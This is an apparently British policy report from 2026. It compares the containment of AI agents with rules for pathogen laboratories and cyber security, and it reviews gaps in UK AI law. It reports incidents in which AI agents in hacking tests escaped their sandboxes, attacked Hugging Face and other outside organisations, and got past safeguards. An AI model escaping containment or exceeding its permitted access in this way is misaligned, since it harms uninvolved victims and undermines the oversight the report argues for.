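If a model's weights get out, the headline's claim could be true, but nobody has shown that it is. The evidence favours the claim for some models and weighs against it for others.

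The largest models would probably spread much less widely than COVID. Each copy needs many GPUs and a huge data transfer, and the few companies that own suitable hardware could look for copies and shut them down. Small models can run on far more machines, and their transfers are harder to distinguish from normal traffic. Two of the Qwen models that copied themselves run on a single data-centre GPU, and Air and colleagues think high-end consumer hardware could run them too. But their weights are already public, so a laboratory leak would add little to the danger. The worst case would be a model as capable as the largest systems that needs as little hardware as the small ones. Developers are moving towards this, as smaller models are improving quickly.

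Theft of the weights would remove some of the obstacles. A criminal group or a foreign government could supply its own GPUs, so the model wouldn't have to find hosts, and the thief would protect the copy from anyone trying to switch it off. R₀ would then matter very little, because a single stolen copy could stay in use for years.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments help protect model weights. Protecting the weights deserves priority because, while they remain in the laboratory, one organisation can stop every agent that runs on them. Once they are out, containment depends on finding every copy and on whether anyone has the legal power to switch it off.

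## How laboratories handling dangerous pathogens are regulated

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, oversees laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. It can inspect them, prosecute them and in some cases order them to stop work. AISI has none of these powers over the laboratories that test AI models.

### The British rules

The system starts by sorting pathogens into four hazard groups. HSE says the groups depend on whether a pathogen can infect people, how ill it makes them, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease.

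| Hazard group | Effect on people | Spread to the community | Vaccine or treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause disease | – | – | Foot-and-mouth virus |
| 2 | Can cause disease | Unlikely | Usually available | Diphtheria bacterium |
| 3 | Can cause severe disease | Possible | Usually available | COVID virus |
| 4 | Causes severe disease | Likely | Usually none | Ebola virus |

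Laboratories have containment levels, also numbered 1 to 4, and the level must match the pathogen's group and the risks of the work. At the higher levels, fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside so that air leaks inwards, and filters clean the air that leaves. The employer must also assess each experiment, including the quantities involved and who might come into contact with the pathogen.

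Foot-and-mouth virus is in the lowest group because it doesn't endanger people. A separate scale for animal diseases puts it in the top category.

HSE publishes an official list of pathogens in groups 2 to 4. A pathogen missing from the list does not automatically belong in group 1, and an employer who wants to work with it must classify it first. HSE did not add the COVID virus until July 2021, when it was the only change in a new edition of *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021).

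A laboratory must notify HSE at least 20 days before it first works with a pathogen from groups 2 to 4, and 30 days before it moves one from group 4. The guidance notes to the form, HSE's *CBA1*, say that this is "not an approval system", but HSE's main page tells laboratories to use the form to obtain "clearance or consent". The 2008 *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee contains an explanation. HSE told the committee that it acknowledged each notice and sent a second letter when it was satisfied that work could begin, so although the law required only notice, HSE in practice treated the notice as an application.

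When the committee reported, laboratories faced stricter rules for two kinds of work. They needed permission for the more dangerous work with genetically modified organisms, and a licence, usually lasting five years, for work with listed animal pathogens. HSE inspected the laboratories, and it also has a strategy for involving its inspectors while a new high-containment building is still under construction.

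Employers must report accidents and "dangerous occurrences" involving pathogens. An inspector can also stop work with animal pathogens before any accident happens. *The Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* requires only that the inspector believe the activity may involve a risk of serious harm to animals, and give reasons. The ban can take effect immediately and lasts until the laboratory has fixed the problem.

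### Birmingham, 1978

In August 1978 doctors diagnosed smallpox in Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham who worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Health officials traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's contacts, and confirmed no further cases.

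There had been earlier warnings. Shooter (1980), in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, reports that two people died in 1973 after an infection that began in a London laboratory. A public inquiry then recommended safety improvements. In 1966 an outbreak in the West Midlands affected 73 people, and the first was thought to be a photographer in the same Birmingham department as Parker.

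An outside expert body, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, had inspected the laboratory and recommended its approval. Four of the six members of Shooter's investigation belonged to that same group, so they were partly reviewing their own organisation's decision. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book on the case by Mark Pallen, describes the research team as underfunded and its rooms as inadequate. Mortimer concludes that scientists' attachment to their work can cloud their judgement of its safety.

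Nobody has established how the virus reached Parker. HSE prosecuted the university, but the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons, and the university disputed much of Shooter's report. The government still thought the recommendations on inspecting laboratories and controlling their work were worth adopting, and by 1980 it had acted on some and was consulting on others. Regulators of AI may likewise have to act before anyone has established why an agent behaved as it did.

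### Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms in Surrey in August 2007. Two organisations on a shared site at nearby Pirbright were using the same strain, which scientists did not believe was circulating in nature. The Institute for Animal Health worked with small amounts in its laboratories, while Merial, a vaccine company, had grown 12,000 litres.

Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, had "very little doubt" that the virus came from the site but could not say with confidence which organisation had released it. HSE found no failure in the laboratories' air filters or pressure systems. The virus most likely escaped through the drains. Merial's chemical treatment probably left some live virus in its waste, which flowed through old pipes to a final treatment plant the company shared with the institute.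 The pipes probably leaked, and contractors' vehicles may have carried contaminated soil to a farm.

Government inspectors had already recognised that live virus could enter the pipes, so they counted the pipes as part of the highest level of containment. The institute, Merial and the environment department (Defra) had discussed replacing them for years but had not found the money. Even so, the institute's safety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste was likely to contain live virus.

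Defra licensed and inspected the site while also paying for about 65% of the institute's work there. Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, called this a conflict of interest and concluded that an independent regulator would at least have checked that the drains were working. Defra had assigned less than half of one vet's time to all the laboratories in the top category. Early estimates put the cost of the outbreak at over £100 million.

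Defra did not accept that regulation was to blame. One of its officials, Nick Coulson, told the Commons committee that biosecurity was the job of the site's managers. Callaghan agreed that managers have the main responsibility, but found that nobody at Pirbright was clearly in charge of biosecurity for the whole site. An inspector with more time and no stake in the institute's work would have had a good chance of noticing both problems. Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak* quotes Iain Anderson's later official review, which called the outbreak "an avoidable event that should never have happened".

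HSE took over inspection and enforcement in April 2008. Callaghan had also wanted a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens by the end of that year, but this proved impossible because the rules rest on different Acts of Parliament and involve devolved powers, according to HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*. Since April 2015, HSE has also handled the licences for animal pathogens, according to its *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements*.

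The new regulator could act before an escape, and it later took the Pirbright laboratory to court over two incidents, in November 2012 and January 2013, in which no virus got out. Farmers Weekly's *Pirbright fined for foot-and-mouth trial failings* reports that the first incident, a loss of air pressure control, was discovered only when investigators looked into the second, because there was no effective alarm. The laboratory pleaded guilty to eight breaches and had to pay £72,350 in fines and costs.

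### How often pathogens escape

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports. They found 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. Errors in procedure caused 69% of the infections. They also found 16 accidental pathogen escapes, 12 of which went beyond the laboratory's outer barrier.

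Most escapes made nobody ill, but in the worst, 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic, and the Beijing escape led to 11 cases. Both British escapes were in Surrey. One was the escape at Pirbright, and the other was a release of anthrax from a government veterinary laboratory in 2012, which infected nobody.

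Blacksell and colleagues warn that these figures may cover only a small part of the total, because there is no formal worldwide system for reporting such accidents, and that the reports they found may lean towards the more serious ones. American figures give some idea of how much a reporting system can add. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports received by the US Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them, about one in 58, involved an infection, and none led to a death or to further spread. The American authorities could therefore also learn from hundreds of reports that involved no infection. The two counts use different definitions, so they do not show that Blacksell and colleagues missed hundreds of escapes.

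### The origin of COVID

Nobody has established whether COVID began with a laboratory accident. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that spread from animals to people was the "best supported hypothesis". It found no scientific evidence that the virus escaped from a laboratory after being manipulated there. The University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025) describes the findings. The four virologists who wrote it have argued for a natural origin since 2020.

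The advisory group left the question open. Magee's *The Pandemic Risk of "What I've Never Seen Before"* quotes the statement that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" from a WHO report of the same year. In September 2026 Honigsbaum still called the origin an "on-going controversy".

The case for regulating laboratories doesn't depend on whether COVID came from one. Pathogens have certainly escaped from other laboratories, and Britain wrote most of the rules described here before COVID.

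### Virology or heavy industry?

Rasmussen satirically retells the year's AI incidents as if the escaped models were viruses, and imagines an ordinary person reacting to the news. A virus from "Lab 1" infects a competitor, then other laboratories admit to their own leaks. The person asks for an investigation, then for stricter regulation, then for somebody other than the laboratories to be in charge. The satire works because few people would let virologists continue to operate this way.

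Rasmussen goes too far in saying that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", because Pirbright had a licence and government inspectors when the virus escaped. Her stronger point is that virologists answer to someone outside their own laboratory. After Pirbright, the government could replace the inspector, and the new one could take the laboratory to court.

Honigsbaum draws on the dispute over gain-of-function research. He writes mainly about whether people could use AI to design pathogens, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about that month. Honigsbaum says he cannot judge how serious the danger is. He reports that Kristian Andersen, one of the four virologists in the Sydney article, objects to AI companies deciding which biological research is too dangerous to continue. Rasmussen suspects that AI companies talk about bioweapons to distract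 from the safety of their own products and avoid regulation. But Amodei asked for government regulation in his letter, which makes that explanation less convincing, at least for Anthropic.

The gain-of-function dispute is also relevant to escaped agents, although Honigsbaum does not use it this way. In both fields, researchers may create a dangerous ability in order to understand it, which raises the question of whether an experiment is worth doing at all, as well as how to contain it. Honigsbaum reports that the US government has made the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments harder to carry out, and the Washington Examiner op-ed describes a ban on funding them. The op-ed rejects such an extreme approach to AI but argues that only the federal government can impose real guardrails.

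In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, prefers a comparison with industrial accidents. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, the organisations directly affected had chosen the product. Hugging Face, however, had no contract covering OpenAI's tests and was "simply downwind", like a town near a chemical plant. Governments regulate chemical plants because an accident can harm people outside the site, and Mogull expects them to regulate AI laboratories too if the laboratories cannot show that they are in control.

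Mogull's chemical comparison explains better than virology does why the victims need protection, without assuming that AI spreads like a disease. Callaghan had already compared pathogen laboratories with the chemical, petroleum and nuclear industries, where failure can also be catastrophic. Mogull's comparison is weaker on who will be harmed. A chemical cloud goes where the wind takes it, but OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face because they inferred that it held something useful, so nobody could have mapped in advance who was at risk.

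### What carries over to AI

Graded containment is harder to apply to AI because a laboratory usually knows a pathogen's hazard group before it starts work, but an AI developer learns what a new model can do by testing it. In Astra's case, more than three weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and news of the Critical rating. A cyber evaluation can also be the most dangerous thing a developer does with a model.

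Like untested AI models, new and altered organisms can have properties that researchers don't fully know. British rules do not let biologists assume that an unlisted pathogen is harmless. Applied to AI, the same principle would keep an untested model under strict containment until tests showed that it needed less.

However, a single rating would not be enough. At Pirbright, the institute and Merial handled the same virus, but Merial's 12,000 litres posed a different problem from the institute's small experiments. Similarly, 1,200 agents sharing a message board can do things that one copy of the model cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating measured its hacking ability, not its willingness to join an attack on a stranger.

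Strict containment also has drawbacks. Witnesses told the Commons committee that too many microbes were being moved into the dangerous categories, and feared that people would lose sight of which ones were truly dangerous. The committee worried that unnecessary precautions could make important research unaffordable. If every AI model had to be kept under the strictest containment, laboratories might take it less seriously for the few that needed it.

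Advance notice could work for AI if it were required before a laboratory's first hacking tests of a new model, rather than before every test. No regulator could have considered each of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs 20 days ahead. HSE likewise asks for notice when a laboratory first works with a particular pathogen, not before every experiment.

Inspecting AI containment is less conclusive than inspecting a biological laboratory. An inspector can establish that a drain is sound, but nobody can certify that software has no unknown flaws, and AI agents, unlike viruses, can look for a way out. Inspectors could still have found much of what went wrong in July. Like the drains at Pirbright, Artifactory was a shared service that ran through the containment, and weeks before the attack some staff knew it was letting agents out. An inspector could have asked who was responsible for it and whether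 anyone was monitoring the tests.

Callaghan's question about who is in charge of a shared site applies equally to Anthropic's tests, which ran in an environment that another company had built. Both companies needed to know who was responsible for checking that the internet connection was off.

Turning AISI into a regulator could create a conflict of interest like the one at Pirbright. AISI knows far more about testing AI than Defra's part-time inspector could have known about every laboratory in the top category. But it also runs hacking tests, had a leak in July and depends on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. By Callaghan's reasoning, a separate body should carry out the inspections, though it could still take technical advice from AISI.

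## Rules for organisations that could be attacked

Britain has made more progress on rules for the organisations an escaped agent might attack than on rules for the laboratories it might escape from. Nearly every measure in the IBTimes UK article applies to possible victims. These are ordinary cyber security measures, meant mainly for attacks by criminals and foreign governments. The bill mentioned at the end of the article went before Parliament in November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face.

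### AISI's advice

After its own incident, AISI told businesses that the most effective response was still "standard cyber hygiene", meaning routine precautions. It wanted organisations to require all their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for organisations with basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malware, and software updates. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical assessment by an outside assessor.

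AISI also recommended Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to potential threats. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs it. AISI wanted company boards to take responsibility for cyber security instead of leaving it to technical staff.

Its advice to be careful with outside code is the most relevant to what happened in July. A maintainer refused the agent's malicious pull request, and the member of the public who ran the code did so in an isolated environment. Reviewing strangers' code is not one of the five Cyber Essentials areas, so an organisation with the certificate could still have accepted the pull request.

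### What businesses actually do

IBTimes UK compared this advice with four official figures and quoted all four correctly. They come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned with the Home Office. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent British businesses. The survey excluded sole traders and businesses with no computers or online presence.

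| Measure | All businesses | Businesses with 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Holds Cyber Essentials | 5% | 35% |
| Has controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 70% |
| Has a board member responsible for cyber security | 31% | 68% |
| Reviews the risks from its immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |
| Requires suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials | 3% | 26% |
| Has a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 73% |

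The figures for all businesses mostly reflect very small firms. Among those with fewer than ten employees, 29% have a responsible board member, close to the overall 31%. Some small firms have no formal board. Large businesses do much better on every measure, although only 155 of them took part.

Certification also understates how many businesses take precautions, because nearly five times as many reported having all the controls as reported holding the certificate. But businesses reported this themselves, and 18% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation held Cyber Essentials or a similar certificate, even though they were the people with the most responsibility for cyber security there.

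Only 3% of businesses require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers, though the share of large businesses that do rose from 10% to 26% in a year. IBTimes UK left out the 3% figure, which bears most directly on AISI's advice. Ipsos finished its interviews about seven months before the Hugging Face attack, so none of these figures reflects any response to it.

The 34% figure is the share of businesses that have a policy on updates. Some of them may not follow it, and a small firm whose computers update themselves may be fully up to date without one.

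### Why a fortnight may be too long

Rob Joyce, the former US official whom IBTimes UK quoted, argues that even businesses with a 14-day policy for installing updates are now too slow. In August he told the Black Hat conference that organisations should update internet-facing devices as soon as updates arrive and accept the risk of an outage. According to IBTimes UK, the 14-day period dates from a time when skilled people needed weeks to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack.

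An update that fixes a flaw can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. This may have happened with a Lantronix device, which somebody attacked after the company fixed the flaw but two weeks before researchers published the details, according to IT Pro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them*. AI can speed up this kind of work.

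The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack, puts the average at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026. The site's forecast for 2027 is one minute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026), but this is highly speculative. The averages leave out flaws that nobody ever exploits, but a deadline for dealing with flaws has to be short enough to protect against the ones attackers do use.

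A recent campaign against VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their virtual machines, fits Joyce's argument. SANS, a security training organisation, says the first signs of compromised systems came five days after the fix was released. About 95% of the known victims had appeared within another two days. A business that took the full fortnight to install the fix would have done so a week after that.

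Installing every update immediately can also cause problems. SC Media's *Why CISA's 3-day patching mandate misses the point*, a commentary on a 72-hour rule for US government agencies, argues that old and custom-built systems need thorough testing before anyone changes them, because an untested update can cause the sort of outage that an attacker wants. The commentary also warns of exhausted staff and promotes a different kind of defence, but CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that the danger of outages is real.

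The number of updates is also growing, because AI is finding more flaws. Michael Duffy, a senior US government security official, told Black Hat that the backlog of unfixed flaws was larger than ever, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (2026). Joyce had said in a speech a year earlier that "we suck at patching", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

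SANS recommends a fast track for updates to critical systems that are exposed to the internet, which leaves time to test updates for everything else. This is close to Joyce's proposal, which covered only internet-facing devices.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes the claim that attackers have only now begun to move at "machine speed". His MalwareTech blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that worms have spread automatically for decades and argues that the defences against them don't need AI. He is right that attacks could already spread this fast, as the Slammer worm did in 2003. But attackers can now produce a working attack more quickly, which is the basis of Joyce's case for faster updates.

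### The PHP shutdowns

In October many organisations had to choose between updating immediately and going offline. Researchers had found two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Roughly 70% of websites whose server language can be identified use PHP, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* (2026).

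The developers released fixes on 21 October, a day early because information about the flaws had got out. The NCSC urged organisations to update immediately or consider shutting systems down. IT Pro's *'I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time'* reports that dozens of British government services went offline as a precaution. Japan's finance ministry and the Port of Rotterdam did the same. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates the shutdowns to 22 October, but The Indian Express reports that sites went down on the 21st.

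Even an organisation that updated within minutes would have been exposed for several days. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before a fix was available, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Nearly a week after the fixes came out, 32.5 million PHP services still appeared to be running vulnerable versions. The true number is uncertain because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number and many servers don't reveal their version.

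Researchers had used AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for flaws and then worked with PHP's developers to fix them, so the shutdowns were not the result of a lab leak. Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face three months earlier, but this time it was doing what its users wanted.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The measures described so far are mostly voluntary. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose legal duties, but only on certain organisations. It updates regulations from 2018 and extends them to new groups, which Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* sets out:

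| Group | Covered since 2018? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure | Yes | Operators of essential services |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services | Yes | "Relevant" providers, as the law defines them |
| Companies that manage other organisations' IT | No | Some medium and large companies |
| Data centres | No | 1 megawatt or more, or 10 if the centre serves only its owner |
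| Companies that control household appliances remotely | No | 300 megawatts or more of electrical load |
| Critical suppliers to the organisations above | No | Only those that a regulator designates |

An organisation would have to notify its regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours, according to Felix in *Building a resilient nation*. It would also have to tell customers about significant incidents. Penalties would go up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The 4% figure is larger for any company with a turnover above £425 million.

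Ministers will set much of the detail, including the duties of critical suppliers, in secondary legislation, which they write under powers that an Act gives them. Felix says they could also use it to bring new kinds of organisation under the rules without another Act. That would let them respond quickly to new threats, but businesses can't yet know exactly what they will have to do.

The Bill left the Commons in June and had reached report stage in the Lords when Mondaq published *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Peers had debated amendments on AI, and Parliament rejected one that would have created a "kill switch". On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber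 threats*.

On 1 December, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the Bill as "upcoming". The Bill is not expected to be enforced until 2028, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026).

### Would it have applied in July?

If the Bill had been in force in July, it might have covered Hugging Face. The company stores other developers' models and data on its servers, so it could count as a cloud computing service. If it does, the 2018 regulations might already apply to it. Much would depend on the legal definition and on how the rules treat companies based abroad.

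A 24-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference to the attack. Hugging Face probably noticed the agents on about 13 July and announced the attack on the 16th, so a British regulator might have heard about it two days sooner. But the company had already shut the agents out, and it did not know whose they were.

The Bill would probably not have applied to OpenAI's hacking tests. It could cover OpenAI if the company ran a large enough data centre in Britain or if its public products counted as cloud services, but OpenAI's duties would then concern the security of those services. None of the main provisions would have required it to report that its own agents had attacked another company.

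AISI is part of a government department, and the groups in the Bill include neither government departments nor the volunteers whose project AISI's agent attacked. GitHub, which hosted the project, might count as a cloud service, but the agent mostly misused GitHub's ordinary features rather than breaking into the company.

Requiring victims to report an attack also doesn't help if they don't notice it. The organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and only Anthropic's own search uncovered those cases.

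### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disrupted the websites for the state pension, universal credit and other benefits, but payments continued as normal. The department took services offline as a precaution on the evening of 26 November, and some stayed down for more than 48 hours. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the department assigned 600 extra staff to its helplines.

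The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He said there was no evidence that they had taken personal data, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government has not named the attackers or the tools, so his statement about AI is an early assessment.

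An attack by people using AI is misuse, not a lab leak, and no public information about the DWP attack suggests that an agent escaped from a lab. Stricter rules for AI testing would not have prevented this kind of attack, but better defences might have.

The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The incident came to light in September. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a similar major attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable", according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026).

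Victims can often use the same defences whether an attack comes from a criminal or an escaped agent. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports the NCSC as saying that recent AI-assisted attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were not new. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports AISI's emphasis on basic security, which the government itself has struggled to achieve. techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security* reports that in January the government admitted it would miss its 2030 target of protecting all public bodies against known weaknesses and methods of attack.

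### The National Cyber Action Plan

That admission came in the Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers the public sector. A separate National Cyber Action Plan for the wider economy was due by the end of 2025, but Martin reports that officials now intend to publish it on 9 December 2026.

The government plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers, and to require medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. Both measures still need legislation, in a planned National Security Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) also promises £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses.

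These measures would do little about lab leaks. OpenAI's agents did not ask Hugging Face for money, so a duty to report ransomware would not have covered the attack. The October budget is more relevant because it included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with threats from agents acting autonomously.

The government also has a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which asks businesses to put cyber security on the board's agenda and manage the risks from their suppliers, much as AISI advises. The pledge launched in July with just over 60 signatories, including Vodafone and Marks & Spencer (Muncaster, 2026, *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*).

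### How much better defences would help

Better defences could have limited the damage at Hugging Face considerably. Cancelling exposed credentials and giving each program only the access it needs would have made it harder for the agents to get in and spread. Both measures can help even when there is no update to install, because they don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

Even good precautions leave gaps. Claude got into a security company's live database through a system the company apparently used to examine new software in isolation.

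Organisations also have to respond quickly once they notice an attack. In September AI agents carried out much of an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure, which helps get security flaws fixed. The institute detected the attack within 19 minutes, but it took another 19 hours to begin its response and nine more to contain the threat, according to an analysis reported by Infosecurity Magazine. Staff with the authority to disconnect systems at night might shorten that delay, but a certificate or faster updates would not.

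Regulation may be least likely to help the organisations that need help most. Agents have picked some of their victims by mistake, and no regulator could have predicted those choices and designated the victims as critical suppliers. Requiring every organisation to have strong defences would cover them, but it would place a heavy burden on volunteers and very small firms to guard against a rare event.

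Defences are worth improving because they also protect against criminals, who attack far more often than escaped agents do. But a laboratory that contains its agents protects everyone they might have attacked, which no single organisation's defences can do. Relying on defences also leaves victims paying for a risk that somebody else created. Martin says the government plans to consult next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", which could be a chance to change that.

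## Rules for the laboratories that build and test AI

By the summer of 2026, Parliament had never passed a law on building or testing advanced AI models. If OpenAI had run its July hacking tests in London, British law would not have required it to notify a regulator, ask permission or prove that its sandbox worked. By contrast, a laboratory must give HSE 20 days' notice before starting work on the diphtheria bacterium.

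### The law in summer 2026

The nearest thing to an AI safety law was a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by mid-October, according to Rough (2026) in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*. AISI tested models with the companies' consent. No regulator could test an AI system before its release or block a release that seemed too dangerous, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

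This was partly deliberate. In a written answer of February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the government wanted the "vast majority" of AI systems regulated at the point of use because AI has so many applications. Medical regulators would deal with AI in hospitals, and financial regulators with AI in banks. That works badly for a laboratory test, which has no customer and no point of use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

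Other countries' rules had a similar weakness. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined American and European rules as of 2025 and found that they focus on systems offered to outside users. A company may use its most capable systems internally, for example to automate its own research, and unclear wording can leave that use outside the rules.

Two older areas of law apply to everyone, including AI laboratories, but neither suits these incidents well. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who gains unauthorised access to a computer commits a crime only if they know the access is unauthorised. A court cannot convict an AI agent, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI or AISI knew their agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue.

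The other is negligence, which lets a victim sue for compensation. The victim must show that the laboratory owed them a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and so caused damage that it should have foreseen. Hugging Face could point out that some OpenAI staff had known since late May that agents were reaching the internet. However, English courts are reluctant to award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, which is much of what a break-in causes. The prospect of a lawsuit may also make a laboratory more careful, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a sandbox before any harm occurs.

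### Pressure for a new law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year contained a similar commitment. By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do this, which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributes to competing priorities. That month more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Narayan replied in a Commons debate on 10 December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *ai safety* (2025), that the government wanted to balance growth and safety. He also described plans for an "AI growth lab" where businesses could try out products under modified regulations.

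The government had not changed course by the following summer. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records one peer's complaint that ministers were legislating on cyber security but had hesitated over AI safety. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in, another peer asked about AI legislation. The minister's reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited AISI and a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill".

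Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face.

Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. It also proposed something close to a licence, under which high-risk systems could need approval before release or deployment, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, but it uses the OpenAI incident as evidence that AI can override instructions, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*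 notes. If approval were needed only before release, the rule would not have covered a test of a model that was never going to be released.

According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, more than 70 MPs and peers wanted to go much further, backing calls for a ban aimed at artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than any human.

Narayan did not rule out compulsory testing. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later Byrne's committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, then AISI and senior officials. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security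 risks* (2026), Byrne said the officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when it would act.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament to deal with ten gaps in British safeguards. The table lists the gaps and the committee's remedies, which SCL, a society for technology lawyers, describes in detail. The last column gives an assessment of whether each remedy would have made a difference to the July tests.

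| Gap | What the committee wants | Relevance to the July tests |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Ministers set the limits, using technical evidence from AISI | Relevant if the limits covered tests as well as products |
| Access to models | Legal powers to obtain it | Relevant if the powers covered unreleased prototypes |
| Independent verification | A regulator can demand outside checks of a company's safety claims | Relevant if the checks included the sandbox |
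| Internal deployment, training and containment | Safeguards during development | Directly relevant |
| Safety evidence before release | Compulsory assessments, with independent scrutiny, before high-risk systems go into use | Little: GPT-5.6 Sol was already public and the prototype was not for release |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory reports, including near misses | Relevant from May, when agents first reached the internet |
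| Power to stop | A regulator can restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | Relevant if the regulator knew of the danger |
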